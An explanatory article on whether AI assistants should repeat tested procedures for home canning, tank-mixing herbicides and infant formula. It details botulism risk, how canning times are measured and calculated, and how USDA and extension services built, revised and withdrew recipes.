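# Should AI assistants defer to tested procedures in canning, pesticide mixing and infant formula preparation?

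## The question and the background it needs

AI assistants answer questions about home canning, pesticide mixing and infant formula preparation, all fields where public institutions test procedures before recommending them. A wrong answer can injure people who had no way to notice the error, so it matters whether an assistant repeats the tested procedure or works out its own.

A cook wants to can a family salsa and asks an AI assistant how long to boil the sealed jars. A farmer has two herbicides and asks which goes into the spray tank first. A parent has a 5-ounce bottle and asks how much powdered formula to put in it. In each case the assistant could repeat a tested procedure, adapt one, write a new one, or decline to give any.

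The salsa question is common enough that the National Center for Home Food Preservation, a US center for canning advice at the University of Georgia, has a standing reply. According to its 2008 notice *Burning Issue*, nobody can give a canning time for a homemade salsa without detailed knowledge of the recipe, the preparation, and the acidity and consistency of the finished product. *Your Favorite Salsa Recipe…Is it Safe to Can?* explains that the center has no money or staff to test individual recipes. An assistant could offer the cook a different, tested salsa recipe, add lemon juice to the family recipe until it resembled a tested one, or estimate a time from the list of ingredients. It could also give no time and suggest freezing the salsa, as the center does.

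Farmers mix herbicides in one tank to save time and tractor passes, according to Oklahoma State University Extension's *Herbicide Mixing Order for Effective Pesticide Application*. Products that do not mix well can form a gel or sludge that clogs the nozzles, or can weaken each other, according to South Dakota State University (SDSU) Extension (2026). K-State Agronomy eUpdate's *Herbicide applications* treats the product labels as the final authority on mixing order. Where a label is unclear, it recommends a jar test, in which the farmer shakes small amounts of the products together in a jar and checks the result. SDSU Extension advises letting the jar stand for 30 to 60 minutes before checking. An assistant could repeat the order on the label. If the labels do not cover the combination, it could work out an order from general rules, or describe the jar test without giving an order.

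Abbott's *Powdered Similac® Infant Formula Recipe*, a mixing sheet from the maker of a common US brand, sets the standard strength at one level scoop to 2 fluid ounces of water, so 5 ounces of water in the bottle would need two and a half scoops. Rounding up to three gives 24 calories per ounce instead of the standard 20. The sheet includes that strength too, but a health professional marks on it which recipe a particular baby should have. Contra Costa Health, a county health department in California, advises against half-scoops; for a 3-ounce feeding, it has parents make 6 ounces and divide them. An assistant could extend that advice to three scoops in 6 ounces of water, with the parent using 5 ounces of the mixture. It would also need to know the brand, because the rule in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Tips for preparing imported infant formula* is to mix powder according to the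 label.

### Tested procedures, deference and synthesis

A *tested procedure* is a set of instructions that someone has established by measurement to be safe for a stated product, container and set of conditions, and that an accountable institution publishes. One example is the National Center for Home Food Preservation's *Choice Salsa*. The product is 6 cups of chopped tomatoes, 9 cups of onions and peppers, 1½ cups of bottled lemon or lime juice and 3 teaspoons of salt. The container is a pint or half-pint jar. The jars are processed in boiling water for 15 minutes at elevations up to 1,000 feet, 20 minutes above that up to 6,000 feet, and 25 minutes above 6,000 feet, because water boils at a lower temperature at higher elevations. Staff at the University of Georgia tested the mixture with a wide variety of tomatoes, peppers and onions to ensure it was always acidic enough, and the university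 released it in 2013 under the name of a faculty member. A cook who puts the same salsa in quart jars is no longer following the tested procedure, because no tested time exists for quarts.

A *permitted change* is a departure that the institution itself accepts. The *Choice Salsa* cook may use any kind of pepper and any split between peppers and onions, but may not replace the lemon juice with vinegar or alter the proportions of tomatoes, vegetables and acid. A change permitted in one recipe may not be permitted in another. A salsa list from UC ANR (2025), the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, lets cooks reduce the onions, celery or peppers, but the *Choice Salsa* notes rule this out. According to USU Extension's *Canning Salsa in a Boiling Water Canner*, a set of older Washington State University recipes allowed cooks only to replace vinegar with bottled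 lemon or lime juice and to change the amounts of spices and herbs.

*Deference* means giving the institution's procedure in place of one's own reasoning about what would work. *Strict deference* means giving a tested procedure unchanged, and giving no procedure where none has been tested. A strictly deferring assistant would give the cook the recipe for *Choice Salsa* but no boiling time for the family recipe. *Synthesis* means composing a new procedure from general knowledge or from parts of several sources. An assistant that took the quantity of acid from one tested salsa and the boiling time from another would be synthesizing, even if both numbers came from reliable pages, because nobody has tested the combination. An adaptation that makes only permitted changes is still deference, though not strict deference, and any other adaptation is synthesis.

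### Extension services

Many of the institutions behind these procedures are extension services, the arms of US land-grant universities that turn research into practical advice for the public. Land-grant colleges and universities receive federal or state money under acts of Congress of 1862, 1890 and 1994. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 created the extension system to spread "useful and practical information" on agriculture, home economics and related subjects (Bickell 2024, *The Agricultural Cooperative Extension System*, Congressional Research Service).

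The system has federal, state and local tiers. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), an agency of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), oversees it and distributes federal money. Universities run the state programs, and local agents, with offices in or near almost all of the country's roughly 3,000 counties, work with residents. Bickell counted 110 university programs in fiscal year 2024, with $561.7 million in federal funds. Many of the grants require matching money from state or other nonfederal sources.

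For a home canner, extension usually means a county office that answers questions, hands out recipes and may check the gauge on a pressure canner. A few universities, not the county offices, test recipes, and the results go into publications such as the *USDA Complete Guide to Home Canning*.

### Botulism and the sealed jar

Canning advice is strict mainly because of one bacterium, *Clostridium botulinum*, which makes one of the most potent poisons known. It survives in soil and water as dormant spores. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln notes that the spores are on most fresh food but do no harm there, because the bacterium grows only where there is no air. In a moist, low-acid food between 40°F and 120°F (4°C and 49°C), with less than 2 percent oxygen, the spores can grow into active cells and produce toxin within three to four days. A sealed jar of green beans on a pantry shelf meets all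 these conditions. Canning drives the air out of the jar, so an underheated jar gives the bacterium better conditions for growth than the raw beans did.

Boiling is impractical for such foods. Water boils at 212°F (100°C) at sea level, and killing the spores at that temperature would take 7 to 11 hours, according to Weisskirch (2026) in *Botulism Is Rare Because We Do It Right*, an article for the University of California's food preservation volunteers. A pressure canner raises the boiling point, which shortens the time to a practical length.

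The other defense is acid. Acidity is measured in pH, where a lower number means more acid, and the boundary for canning is pH 4.6. At or below that level, *C. botulinum* spores that survive boiling cannot grow, so a boiling-water canner is enough. Foods above pH 4.6 are classed as low-acid and need a pressure canner. *Home-Canned Foods*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists all fresh vegetables, meat, fish, figs and some tomatoes as low-acid. Salsa combines low-acid onions and peppers with tomatoes that may fall on either side of the boundary, so the added lemon juice or vinegar determines whether boiling is safe.

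A cook cannot check for the toxin at the table, because it may leave no trace that anyone can see, smell or taste, and CDC warns that even a small taste can kill. A bulging lid or a bad smell is a reason to throw a jar out, but a jar without them may still be dangerous. Weisskirch writes that symptoms typically begin 12 to 36 hours after the meal, with blurred vision and trouble swallowing or speaking. Paralysis then moves down the body and can reach the muscles used for breathing. An antitoxin can halt the paralysis but cannot reverse it, and some patients spend weeks or months on a ventilator. Heat destroys the toxin, and CDC advises people to boil low-acid home-canned food for 10 minutes before eating it, plus a minute for every 1,000 feet of elevation. Weisskirch adds that boiling does not make improperly canned food safe.

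Such an error can harm people who had no part in the canning. For a church potluck in Ohio in 2015, someone made potato salad from potatoes they had canned in a boiling-water canner, without reheating them. *Foodborne Botulism Outbreaks in the United States, 2001–2017* (Lúquez, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) reports that 29 of the 77 people who ate at the potluck fell ill and one died.

Such events are rare. Over the 17 years of their review, Lúquez and colleagues counted 326 laboratory-confirmed cases of foodborne botulism in the United States, with a median of 19 a year and 17 deaths, about 5 percent of cases. Home-canned food accounted for 94 of them, or between five and six a year. The figures since then are similar:

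- In 2021 health departments reported 22 foodborne cases, 18 of them laboratory-confirmed, and two deaths. In the table of foods in CDC's *National Botulism Surveillance Summary, 2021*, five of the 18 confirmed cases trace to home-canned beans, meat or potatoes.
- In 2023 there were 17 foodborne cases among 205 cases of botulism of all kinds, according to CDC's *Nationally Notifiable Infectious Diseases and Conditions, United States*. Most of the rest were infant botulism, in which the bacterium grows in a baby's gut.
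- In 2026 there were 10 foodborne cases up to August 29, against 9 at the same point in 2025. Both counts, from CDC's *Weekly cases of notifiable diseases* (2026), are provisional.

The counts are probably close to complete for recognized cases. Doctors can get the antitoxin only through a few public health agencies, so nearly every diagnosis leaves a record, although CDC's *National Botulism Surveillance* acknowledges that some mild or misdiagnosed cases are missed. The counts do not include how many jars of food people can each year or which methods they use, so nobody can calculate the risk per jar from them. Weisskirch argues that the totals are low because tested methods work. That may well be right, but case counts alone cannot separate the effect of good practice from the chance that a badly canned jar turns out to be harmless.

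### What does not count as tested

Plenty of advice about canning, spraying and feeding, good and bad, falls outside the definition of a tested procedure, including general safety principles that are true. A cook with a low-acid salsa can learn which canner to use from the sound principle "Low-acid foods need a pressure canner", but not how many minutes to process the salsa. The National Center for Home Food Preservation had no pressure-canning procedure for such a salsa, so a cook who knew the principle would still have no processing time to follow.

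Expert consensus is agreement among specialists about what usually works. For example, farm advisers use a rule of thumb, with the acronym WALES, for the order in which to add types of pesticide to a tank. Country Guide's *Pest Patrol*, a column in a Canadian farm magazine, calls it a reasonable method for mixtures that the label does not cover, and tells readers to do a jar test first. The test is needed because the rule summarizes experience with many products, and possibly nobody has tried that particular mixture.

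A recipe's popularity reveals little about whether anyone has tested it. In *Adherence of Food Blog Salsa Recipes to Home Canning Guidelines* (Savoie and Perry, 2019), four raters compared 56 salsa posts from 43 food blogs with the USDA guidelines. The blogs averaged about 146,000 Facebook followers. Savoie's *The Missing Ingredient* reports that only five of the recipes, 9 percent, had enough acid for the vegetables in them. Only four gave the right processing time along with when to start timing and how to adjust for altitude. The recipes averaged 0.94 tablespoons of acid per cup of peppers and onions, while *Choice Salsa* works out to about 2.7. The study did not measure the pH of any jars, so it does not show how many of the salsas would have been dangerous.

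### How an assistant arrives at an answer

Extension staff now warn about AI as well as other internet sources. In Oklahoma State University Extension's *Trust the Science and Preserve Food with Confidence* (2026), the food safety specialist Christi Evans told home canners not to be fooled by AI-generated information that looks reliable. Evans gave no error rate, but the way an assistant produces text explains how a canning time can look right without having been tested.

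The core of an assistant is a language model, a program that its developers train on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions are good, and further training then shapes it to give helpful answers. To answer a question, the model calculates which pieces of text are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats. It does not look anything up unless the developer has connected it to a search tool. The training text may well include *Choice Salsa*, but it may also include the food blogs, and both affect the same numbers. If the model writes "process for 15 minutes", the figure may reproduce a published table or blend several recipes, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. For the family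 salsa, that could mean estimating the acidity from the ingredients, which is a clear case of synthesis.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* adds a search step before the model writes its answer. The developer chooses a collection of documents, splits them into passages and indexes them. A search program finds the passages that best match the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model answers from them. An assistant that searches the web does much the same with live pages. The user can compare the answer with the passage, and when an institution revises a procedure, the developer can replace the document without retraining the model.

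The model still writes the answer, though, and can change a number or leave out a condition. The search can also return an accurate passage that does not fit the case. A system that held every page of the national center's website might well respond to a question about the family salsa by finding the *Choice Salsa* table and its time of 15 minutes, which is correct for a different recipe.

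## How a canning procedure is tested

The 15 minutes in the *Choice Salsa* table apply to one recipe because the number comes from laboratory tests of that recipe. A tester fills jars with the food, heats them in a canner and records the temperature inside the jars. The work is directed or its results judged by a *process authority*, a person qualified to decide what heat treatment and acidity make a canned food safe.

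Casulli, the process authority for the University of Georgia and the National Center for Home Food Preservation, describes the steps in *Recap from the National Extension Association of Family and Consumer Sciences conference*. The tester measures the food's acidity and water activity, classifies the food, drives the air out of the canner and finds its coldest spot. The tester then records how fast a jar heats there, calculates the processing time the jar needs and rounds it up.

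### Classifying the food

*Water activity* is a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much of a food's water is available to microbes. Sugar and salt lower it. Commercial processors aim to kill *C. botulinum* spores in low-acid foods with a water activity above 0.85, according to *Preserving Ready-to-Eat Meals Using Microwave Technologies for Future Space Programs*, a 2023 review. Acid foods also need heat, but less of it. Etzel, Willmore and Ingham (2014), in *Heat penetration and thermocouple location in home canning*, name *E. coli* O157:H7 and *Listeria* as the bacteria of concern in acid foods. Molds and yeasts can also spoil these foods.

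A list of ingredients is not enough to classify a mixture as acid or low-acid, because acid moves between the ingredients. Pakola (2002), in *Heat Penetration Studies of Stewed Tomatoes*, a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, tested 2 quarts of chopped Roma tomatoes with a quarter cup each of celery and onion. The raw celery averaged pH 5.77 and the raw onion 5.36, both well into the low-acid range. After pressure canning, the tomatoes, celery, onion and liquid all averaged close to 4.4, which would make the mixture an acid food. Pakola still treated it as low-acid, because the raw tomatoes had ranged from 4.22 to 4.77 and the recipe contained no lemon juice or vinegar to offset a less acidic batch.

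### Measuring heat inside the jar

The gauge on a pressure canner shows pressure, but high temperature kills the spores. In pure steam, each pressure corresponds to one temperature. Air mixed with the steam makes the canner cooler at the same gauge reading, as Elizabeth Andress, a former director of the national center, explains in the Partnership for Food Safety Education's *Home Canning*. To remove the air, the tester lets steam flow out of the vent before closing it, which took 10 minutes in Pakola's trials. If a cook skips this step, the canner will be cooler than the one in the test, and the published time may be too short.

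The *cold spot* is the place that heats most slowly. The Institute for Thermal Processing Specialists' *Retort Processing Guidelines* (2014) applies the term to both the container and the canner, since some positions in a canner heat more slowly than others. Inside a jar, the cold spot's location depends on how heat travels through the food. A thin liquid circulates and carries heat with it (convection), and its cold spot usually lies below the center. A thick food doesn't circulate, so heat passes from particle to particle (conduction) and the center warms last.

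To find the cold spot in the stewed tomatoes, Pakola put temperature probes through the lids of half-pint jars, some reaching the center and others 0.5, 1 or 1.5 inches below it. Pakola compared the positions by *f*h, the number of minutes it takes for the gap between the canner's temperature and the food's to shrink by 90 percent. It averaged 32.5 minutes at the center and 23.9 minutes at the lowest probe, so Pakola took all later readings at the center.

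### From temperatures to minutes

At a constant temperature, heat kills the same share of the surviving spores in a jar in each equal stretch of time. The *D-value* is the time it takes to kill 90 percent of them at a stated temperature. For *C. botulinum* at 121.1°C (250°F), the usual reference temperature, it is about 0.21 minutes, or 13 seconds. A million spores would fall to 100,000 after 0.21 minutes and to 10,000 after 0.42.

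The *z-value* is the rise in temperature that cuts the D-value to a tenth. For *C. botulinum* it is about 10°C, so the D-value is 2.1 minutes at 111.1°C and 21 minutes at 101.1°C.

*Lethality* turns a history of changing temperatures into a single number, the minutes at 121.1°C that would kill the same share of spores. One minute at 111.1°C counts as 0.1 minute, in an example from *Sterilized Processed Cheese*, a 2025 review. The tester adds up these contributions:

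**Lethality = the sum, over every minute, of 10^((T − 121.1)/z)**

T is the temperature at the cold spot in °C. The usual minimum for low-acid food is a lethality of 3 minutes.

Suppose the cold spot stays at 115.6°C (240°F), a common temperature for pressure canning. With z = 10°C, each minute there counts as 10^(−0.55), or 0.28 minutes, so reaching a total of 3 minutes takes about 10.6 minutes. At 100°C, each minute counts as only 0.0078 minutes, so reaching the same total takes about 386 minutes, or 6.4 hours. The 6.4 hours does not include the time the food needs to heat up, and is close to the low end of the 7 to 11 hours that Weisskirch gives for boiling.

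Both figures count only time at the cold spot, and the middle of a jar is far cooler than the canner for much of the process. This is the main reason why *Principles of Home Canning* (1994), part of the USDA guide, gives 20 to 100 minutes for low-acid foods at 240 to 250°F, and not 3 to 11. One of Pakola's half-pint jars shows the delay. The canner stayed at about 121.4°C throughout, and the probe at the center of the jar gave these readings:

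| Minutes after the canner reached 121°C | Temperature at center of jar (°C) | Value of that minute | Lethality so far (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 95.1 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 102.1 | 0.013 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 107.8 | 0.047 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 112.1 | 0.126 | 0.65 |
| 24 | 114.2 | 0.206 | 1.35 |

The last column adds up all 25 one-minute readings, most of which the table leaves out. Measuring the temperature of the canner instead of the jar would have given more than 25 minutes of lethality, when the center of the jar had received 1.35 minutes. The last five readings contributed about 60 percent of that total, so a small error in the final temperature affects the total much more than a large one at the start.

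### Cooling, the slowest jar and rounding up

Pakola's main experiment tested whether small pressure cookers need longer times than the large canners that USDA's recommendations are written for. It used canners of 6, 8 and 17 quarts, with three runs per canner and five half-pint jars per run, for a total of 45 jars. Every run lasted 25 minutes at 121°C.

When Pakola turned off the heat, the centers of the jars averaged between 112 and 114°C, and their lethality averaged only 0.6 to 0.9 minutes. The centers kept warming for another four to six minutes, reaching 116 to 117°C. By the time the jars had cooled in the closed canner, average lethality had reached 3.0 minutes in the 17-quart canner and 4.8 in the 8-quart one. At least 80 percent of the lethality accumulated after the burner was off, so a cook who forces the canner to cool quickly can lose much of the treatment, even after timing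 the process exactly.

An average of 3.0 also means that some jars fell short, so 25 minutes was not enough. To find a longer time, Pakola used a formula that C. O. Ball published in the 1920s: B = *f*h × (log jI − log g). B is the processing time, and I is the gap between the canner's temperature and the food's at the start. The factor j corrects for the delay before the food begins to warm, and g is the gap that may remain at the end if the food is to reach its target. With the formula, the laboratory doesn't have to test every possible time, but it still has to get *f*h and j from measurements of jars.

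The average times were between 33.6 and 36.0 minutes. Pakola used the slowest jar in each canner, which needed 37.3, 35.9 and 37.0 minutes, and rounded each time up to the next five minutes, as is usual in home canning, which gave 40 minutes for all three. Casulli gives a similar example, in which a calculated time of 17 minutes 38 seconds becomes a recommended 20 minutes.

The 40-minute figure is not a recommendation for stewed tomatoes. A leaking seal on the 6-quart canner spoiled its cooling data. The jars also heated more slowly in the 17-quart canner than in the smaller ones, which Pakola had not expected. The five small jars left a lot of empty space in that canner, which may have held pockets of air, and the batches of tomatoes may have differed in thickness. Pakola called for more research before drawing a final conclusion about canner size.

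### Where the 3-minute target comes from

The target comes from experiments that J. R. Esty and K. F. Meyer published in 1922. *100 years of thermal processing research* (Tucker, 2023), a talk by a specialist at the British food research company Campden BRI, summarizes them. Esty and Meyer collected 109 strains of the bacterium from soil, vegetables and botulism outbreaks. They concentrated the spores in a neutral solution, sealed them in small glass tubes and heated the tubes in oil. The most heat-resistant spores took 330 minutes to kill at 100°C, 33 minutes at 110°C and 4 minutes at 120°C. A line through these results gives 2.82 minutes at 121.1°C.

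Food scientists now express the target as *12-D*, or twelve successive reductions of 90 percent, which would leave one spore in a trillion. At 0.21 minutes per reduction, this takes 2.52 minutes, so 3 minutes allows a small margin. Tucker reasons that twelve reductions are about enough because a milliliter can hold only roughly 2.9 trillion spores. Three minutes of lethality, or 14 reductions, would leave no survivors even in a milliliter of solid spores.

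Food contains far fewer spores than that. ACMSF's *Occurrence, Growth and Survival*, from a British government advisory committee on food safety, reports typical counts of 5 to 10 *C. botulinum* spores per kilogram in ingredients for chilled foods, and an estimate of up to 1,200 per kilogram for one vegetable product. Even at 1,200 per kilogram, a 12-D process would leave an average of one living spore in about 800 million kilograms of food.

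Nobody can check a figure like that by counting surviving spores. It is based on the assumptions that the steady decline seen in the laboratory continues far beyond the range where anyone can find survivors, and that spores in food die as fast as spores in a neutral solution. Fat, protein and carbohydrate can all make spores harder to kill, and the wide margin is partly an allowance for such uncertainties. Some evidence suggests that less heat would be enough. Tucker notes that an older process of 3 to 3.5 hours in boiling water, with a lethality of about 1 minute, seems to have controlled the bacterium between 1900 and 1930, though he calls this evidence circumstantial. A jar that misses the target is therefore not necessarily dangerous, but a cook cannot tell how far it missed.

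### Checking the calculation with live spores

Because the calculation rests on these assumptions, laboratories can test it with an *inoculated pack*, in which they put spores into jars of food, process the jars and wait to see which spoil. Toepfer, Reynolds and colleagues (1946) did this for USDA in *Home Canning Processes for Low-Acid Foods*. They based their processing times for 12 vegetables on heat measurements and spore tests on 2,034 pint jars, along with heat measurements from another 1,052 jars and more than 700 cans.

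The researchers used putrefactive anaerobe No. 3679, a relative of *C. botulinum* that produces gas as it grows and withstands somewhat less than twice as much heat. They injected 10,000 spores into the center of each pint jar of vegetables, except for a set of control jars that received none. For each vegetable they tried at least three processing times, including one so short that they expected heavy spoilage, and kept the jars at 86°F (30°C) for 90 days or more. Only one of the 653 control jars spoiled, so the spoilage in the other jars almost certainly came from the added spores.

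The team put 30,000 spores in each quart jar of pork and processed the jars at 240°F. Many jars spoiled after 60 minutes of processing and some after 80, but none after 90 or 100. The recommended processing time became 90 minutes.

In peas, lima beans and corn, some jars spoiled even though their calculated lethality was above 5 minutes, a problem that heat measurements alone would not have revealed. The test spores were evidently harder to kill in those foods than in the neutral solution, so the team raised the lethality targets, in corn's case to 12.8 minutes.

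Toepfer and colleagues also allowed for differences between jars. For snap beans, they aimed for a lethality of 5 minutes, nearly twice the 2.78 minutes they took from Esty and Meyer's data. They chose a processing time at which only about one jar in 200 would fall short of that target. At 240°F, the processing time was 20 minutes for pints and 25 minutes for quarts.

### Why a time does not transfer to another recipe

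Altitude is the easiest change to calculate, because its effect on steam and boiling water is well known, but the calculation has to start from a recipe that somebody has measured at one altitude. At 5,000 feet, a pressure canner at 10 pounds on the gauge is about 3°C cooler than at sea level. With a z-value of 10°C, spores die about half as fast, so canning instructions call for a higher pressure to restore the temperature. A boiling-water canner can't get hotter, so the processing time has to increase, as it does for *Choice Salsa*.

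The effect of jar size on heating can be partly calculated. In a food that heats by conduction, *f*h grows with the square of the jar's radius, so a jar 20 percent wider takes about 44 percent longer to close the same share of the temperature gap. Etzel and colleagues compared this kind of theory with measurements from applesauce, tomato juice and cranberries in syrup, heated in a boiling-water canner. They did three runs per food, each with eight pint jars and a probe at a different height in each jar. Theory predicted an *f*h of 60 to 110 minutes for a typical food in a pint jar. The measured values were close to that range for applesauce (55 minutes) and tomato juice (50 minutes), but only 27 minutes for cranberries.

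This is probably because syrup can move between cranberries. Tomato juice forms a weak gel when it stands still and heats much as applesauce does, even though it looks like a liquid. Thickening a thin soup with flour or cornstarch may make it heat by conduction instead of convection. The center of the jar could then take twice as long to heat, even though the soup's ingredients and acidity would be almost unchanged.

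Piece size and packing have a similar effect, because they determine how much room the liquid has to circulate. For the same jar and target lethality, Toepfer and colleagues recommended 55 minutes for pints of whole-grain corn and 85 for pints of cream-style corn. No general formula gives the extra 30 minutes for smaller pieces in a thicker liquid. The team found it by heating jars of both kinds.

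The choice of canner can also affect how many bacteria a procedure kills. Pakola describes a 1981 experiment in which T. J. Montville added a heat-resistant bacterium to tomatoes and followed USDA's directions in two boiling-water canners. The bacterial count fell by 90 percent 7.4 times over in a canner that held nine pint jars, but only 2.7 times over in one that held seven. Montville attributed the difference to the larger canner taking longer to boil, which heated the jars for longer before the timed process began.

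Food can continue to gain lethality as the jars cool. In Etzel and colleagues' jars, which cooled in open air, cooling supplied 90 percent of the lethality for applesauce and 60 percent for the other two foods. The center heated last but also stayed hot longest, so total lethality was about the same wherever the probe was. All three foods had far more lethality than they needed to control *E. coli*, which is reassuring for anyone who follows a tested recipe for an acid food. Etzel and colleagues also compare the result for tomato juice with the resistance of a tougher spoilage spore, but that comparison is weaker because they calculated the lethality with the z-value for *E. coli*, and another organism may respond differently to temperature.

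Added vegetables can move a recipe across the pH boundary between acid and low-acid foods. In a survey by G. M. Sapers and others, which Pakola reviews, stewed tomatoes and mixtures of tomato and celery were acid foods, while tomatoes with beans or zucchini were low-acid. Soups and Creole sauces included both kinds. Predicting the pH of a new mixture requires knowing the acidity of that batch of tomatoes and how strongly each vegetable resists changes in pH. Measuring the finished food is simpler and safer, though a pH reading does not supply a processing time.

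According to Penn State Extension's *Use Validated Recipes to Preserve Foods*, updated in July 2026, any variation that changes acidity, consistency, texture or the distribution of solids and liquid makes a new product that needs its own test. Testing is slow and expensive, and the page gives this as the reason there are fewer approved recipes than people would like.

Testing may also fail to produce a usable processing time. According to the University of Georgia Cooperative Extension Service's *Canning Pumpkin Butter and Mashed or Pureéd Squashes*, researchers in Minnesota in the 1970s found that pumpkin purees varied too much in thickness for one processing time to cover them all. Later work in Missouri found pumpkin butters with a pH as high as 5.4, and large differences between batches from the same formula. USDA withdrew its directions for mashed squash and kept only those for cubes.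 The National Center for Home Food Preservation's *Beware* warns that acidity varies too much between batches for a single recommendation, even with added vinegar or lemon juice. The Georgia sheet recommends freezing pumpkin butter rather than canning it.

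## How extension services built and maintain the canning procedures

USDA had published canning directions for decades before it withdrew the ones for mashed squash. *Evolution of USDA Home Canning Recommendations*, a timeline from the National Center for Home Food Preservation, begins with a 1909 bulletin on canning vegetables. Dozens of bulletins and revisions followed. Since 1988, USDA has kept its recommendations in a single guide, which university extension specialists largely write and test.

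### The early bulletins

USDA published two home canning bulletins in 1917, but neither made pressure canning the only recommended method for low-acid vegetables. A bulletin by Louise Stanley did so in 1926, four years after Esty and Meyer published their spore experiments. Andress and Kuhn (1983) give the 1926 date in *Critical Review of Home Preservation Literature and Current Research*, which the independent website Healthy Canning quotes.

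During the Second World War, USDA issued a series of canning leaflets and began to measure processing times systematically. Toepfer and colleagues ran their tests on vegetables in this period, and a bulletin on canning meat came out in 1945. According to Healthy Canning, most of today's processing recommendations are still based on research from 1944 to 1946.

When home freezers became popular in the 1950s, USDA moved its research from canning to freezing. In the 1970s and 1980s only universities did research on home canning, often with USDA money, and they did little. USDA nevertheless kept its main fruit and vegetable bulletin in print and revised it in 1957, 1975, 1977 and 1982.

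Canning became popular again in the 1970s. Stacey Warner, an extension home economist, recalled in a Kansas newspaper in 1988 that most of the new canners were young people, whose parents may never have canned. She said botulism cases from home-canned food rose dramatically, while states and canning companies gave differing recommendations. Healthy Canning's *The USDA Complete Guide to Home Canning* reprints the column with other press reports from those years.

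### Kuhn's tests and the 1988 guide

Gerald Kuhn, a food scientist at Pennsylvania State University, was responsible for standardizing the recommendations. He and Elizabeth Andress, who later directed the national center, reviewed the existing research in their 1983 report to USDA. USDA and the university set up a research center at Penn State, where work on a single guide began in 1985. Kuhn and a graduate student, Thomas Dimick, reviewed the existing canning publications and tested the directions in the laboratory.

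The team carried some older procedures into the guide without retesting them, but only if it could find and make sense of the original records behind them. It dropped procedures that failed this check. New experiments covered the acid that tomatoes need and the starch in pie fillings, among other things. Flour and cornstarch slow heating. Penn State Extension's *Why Some Old Canning Recipes Are No Longer Safe* explains that ClearJel, a modified starch, lets heat reach the cold spots in the jar, and most of the guide's fruit pie fillings use it.

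The *Complete Guide to Home Canning* came out in August 1988. It replaced four bulletins, which covered fruits and vegetables, jams and jellies, pickles, and meat and poultry. Each later edition has made the one before it obsolete. A second printing in 1989 mainly corrected typing errors, and North Dakota State University (2026) describes the 1994 changes as a major overhaul.

Extension staff now treat 1994 as a cutoff. Penn State Extension's *Update Canning Recipes* warns that most processing times in books from before that year are inadequate. Although most current times originated in the 1940s, an old book can contain a sound time from the 1946 tests next to an unsound one from somewhere else, and a reader can't tell them apart. Anyone can apply a cutoff date, though it rejects some good procedures along with the bad.

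### The national center

In 2000 the USDA agency that is now NIFA set up the National Center for Home Food Preservation with the University of Georgia, which leads the work. Andress became the center's director. According to Food Safety News' *Gardening Is Back and Canning Won't Be Far Behind* (2011), Georgia's extension staff won two grants that ran for five years and used them to review the research since USDA's last major work, develop more than 30 new canning recommendations, and produce a website, a video series and a free online course.

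The center's staff also revised the guide. USDA publishes it, but university staff did most of the recent testing, some of it at other universities. The acknowledgments in the *Complete Guide to Home Canning* (2015) credit Washington State University researchers with the work on six salsas and University of Alaska researchers with the procedure for fish in quart jars. Margy Woodburn of Oregon State University studied how to acidify Asian pears and figs.

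### Recipes that the guide leaves out

A food can be missing from the guide even though it never failed a test. One example is hominy, which is corn soaked in lye to remove the hulls. Older publications had directions for canning it. In March 1989 Kuhn told University of Missouri Extension that the team had left out some old products because their quality was poor and few people still made them. Food-grade lye was also expensive, hard to find and dangerous to handle at home. Nobody had recently tested the old recipes, so Missouri's staff could not assure callers that they were safe. The vegetable chapter of USDA's *Complete Guide to Home Canning* (1994) does not mention hominy. The national center has since offered a hominy recipe that uses no lye.

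The team dropped summer squash because it could not find the records behind the old directions. The 1994 contents list includes cubed winter squash, tomatoes with okra or zucchini, and zucchini in pineapple juice, but no plain zucchini.

An assistant can truthfully tell a cook that the guide has no procedure for hominy or plain zucchini, but it would be wrong to add that tests had shown either to be unsafe. The advice against canning pumpkin butter, however, is based on measurements.

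### Advice that the institutions withdrew

The USDA guide had directions for canning elderberries, but new measurements undermined them. A study published in January 2015 analyzed 429 samples from 12 kinds of elderberry grown in Oregon and Missouri. Their pH averaged 4.92 and ranged from 4.73 to 5.19, all above the 4.6 limit for boiling-water canning. Barbara Ingham, a food scientist at the University of Wisconsin, told cooks in *Elderberries* (2020) to freeze the fruit or juice instead. She added that the national center was already updating its berry recommendations but that the USDA guide would take longer.

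In July 2020, more than five years after the measurements came out, the University of Georgia published *Important 2020 Changes to So Easy to Preserve, 6th ed* (Andress, 2020), a one-page list of corrections to its canning book. The university removed elderberries from the berry instructions and asked owners of older copies to make the change by hand or keep the sheet in the book.

The crop itself may not have changed. Healthy Canning attributes the withdrawal to newly available low-acid varieties, while Ingham writes only that the traditional recipes were older than the research. In either case, the directions relied on a more acidic berry than some cooks were using.

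The advice on elderberries has since become more specific. Ingham made an exception for jam and jelly if the cook weighs the ingredients. Jam needs at least 18.9 ounces of sugar for each pound of fruit pulp, and the lemon juice in the recipe does not make up for too little sugar. Penn State Extension's *Safe Elderberry Jelly Recipe for Canning* also calls for weighing the juice and sugar. Oregon State University Extension (2024) distinguishes four major types of elderberry and varies its instructions by the acidity of each.

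Progress on white peaches has been slower. In its 1994 guide, USDA told cooks to choose ripe, mature peaches and did not mention flesh color. The National Center for Home Food Preservation's *Peaches-Halved or Sliced* now limits the procedure to yellow peaches because some white varieties have a pH above 4.6. The center has no pressure-canning time for white peaches and no tested way to acidify them, so it recommends freezing them.

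The warning appeared on the center's website before it appeared in the Georgia book. UC ANR's *2018 Recommendations on Canning White Peaches and Nectarines* (2018) quotes it from the site, and Andress added a version to *So Easy to Preserve* in 2020. Someone using only an older printing of the book would have found a procedure without the warning. In July 2025, UC ANR (2025) reported that there was still no research on how to can white peaches safely at home.

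In the sheet, Andress also rewords a general rule about mixtures of tomatoes and other vegetables. Without a tested recipe, the cook must use a pressure canner. The right processing time might be that of the vegetable that needs longest, but "that may not always be the case." An assistant that looked up each ingredient and used the longest time would be relying on a shortcut that the university does not guarantee.

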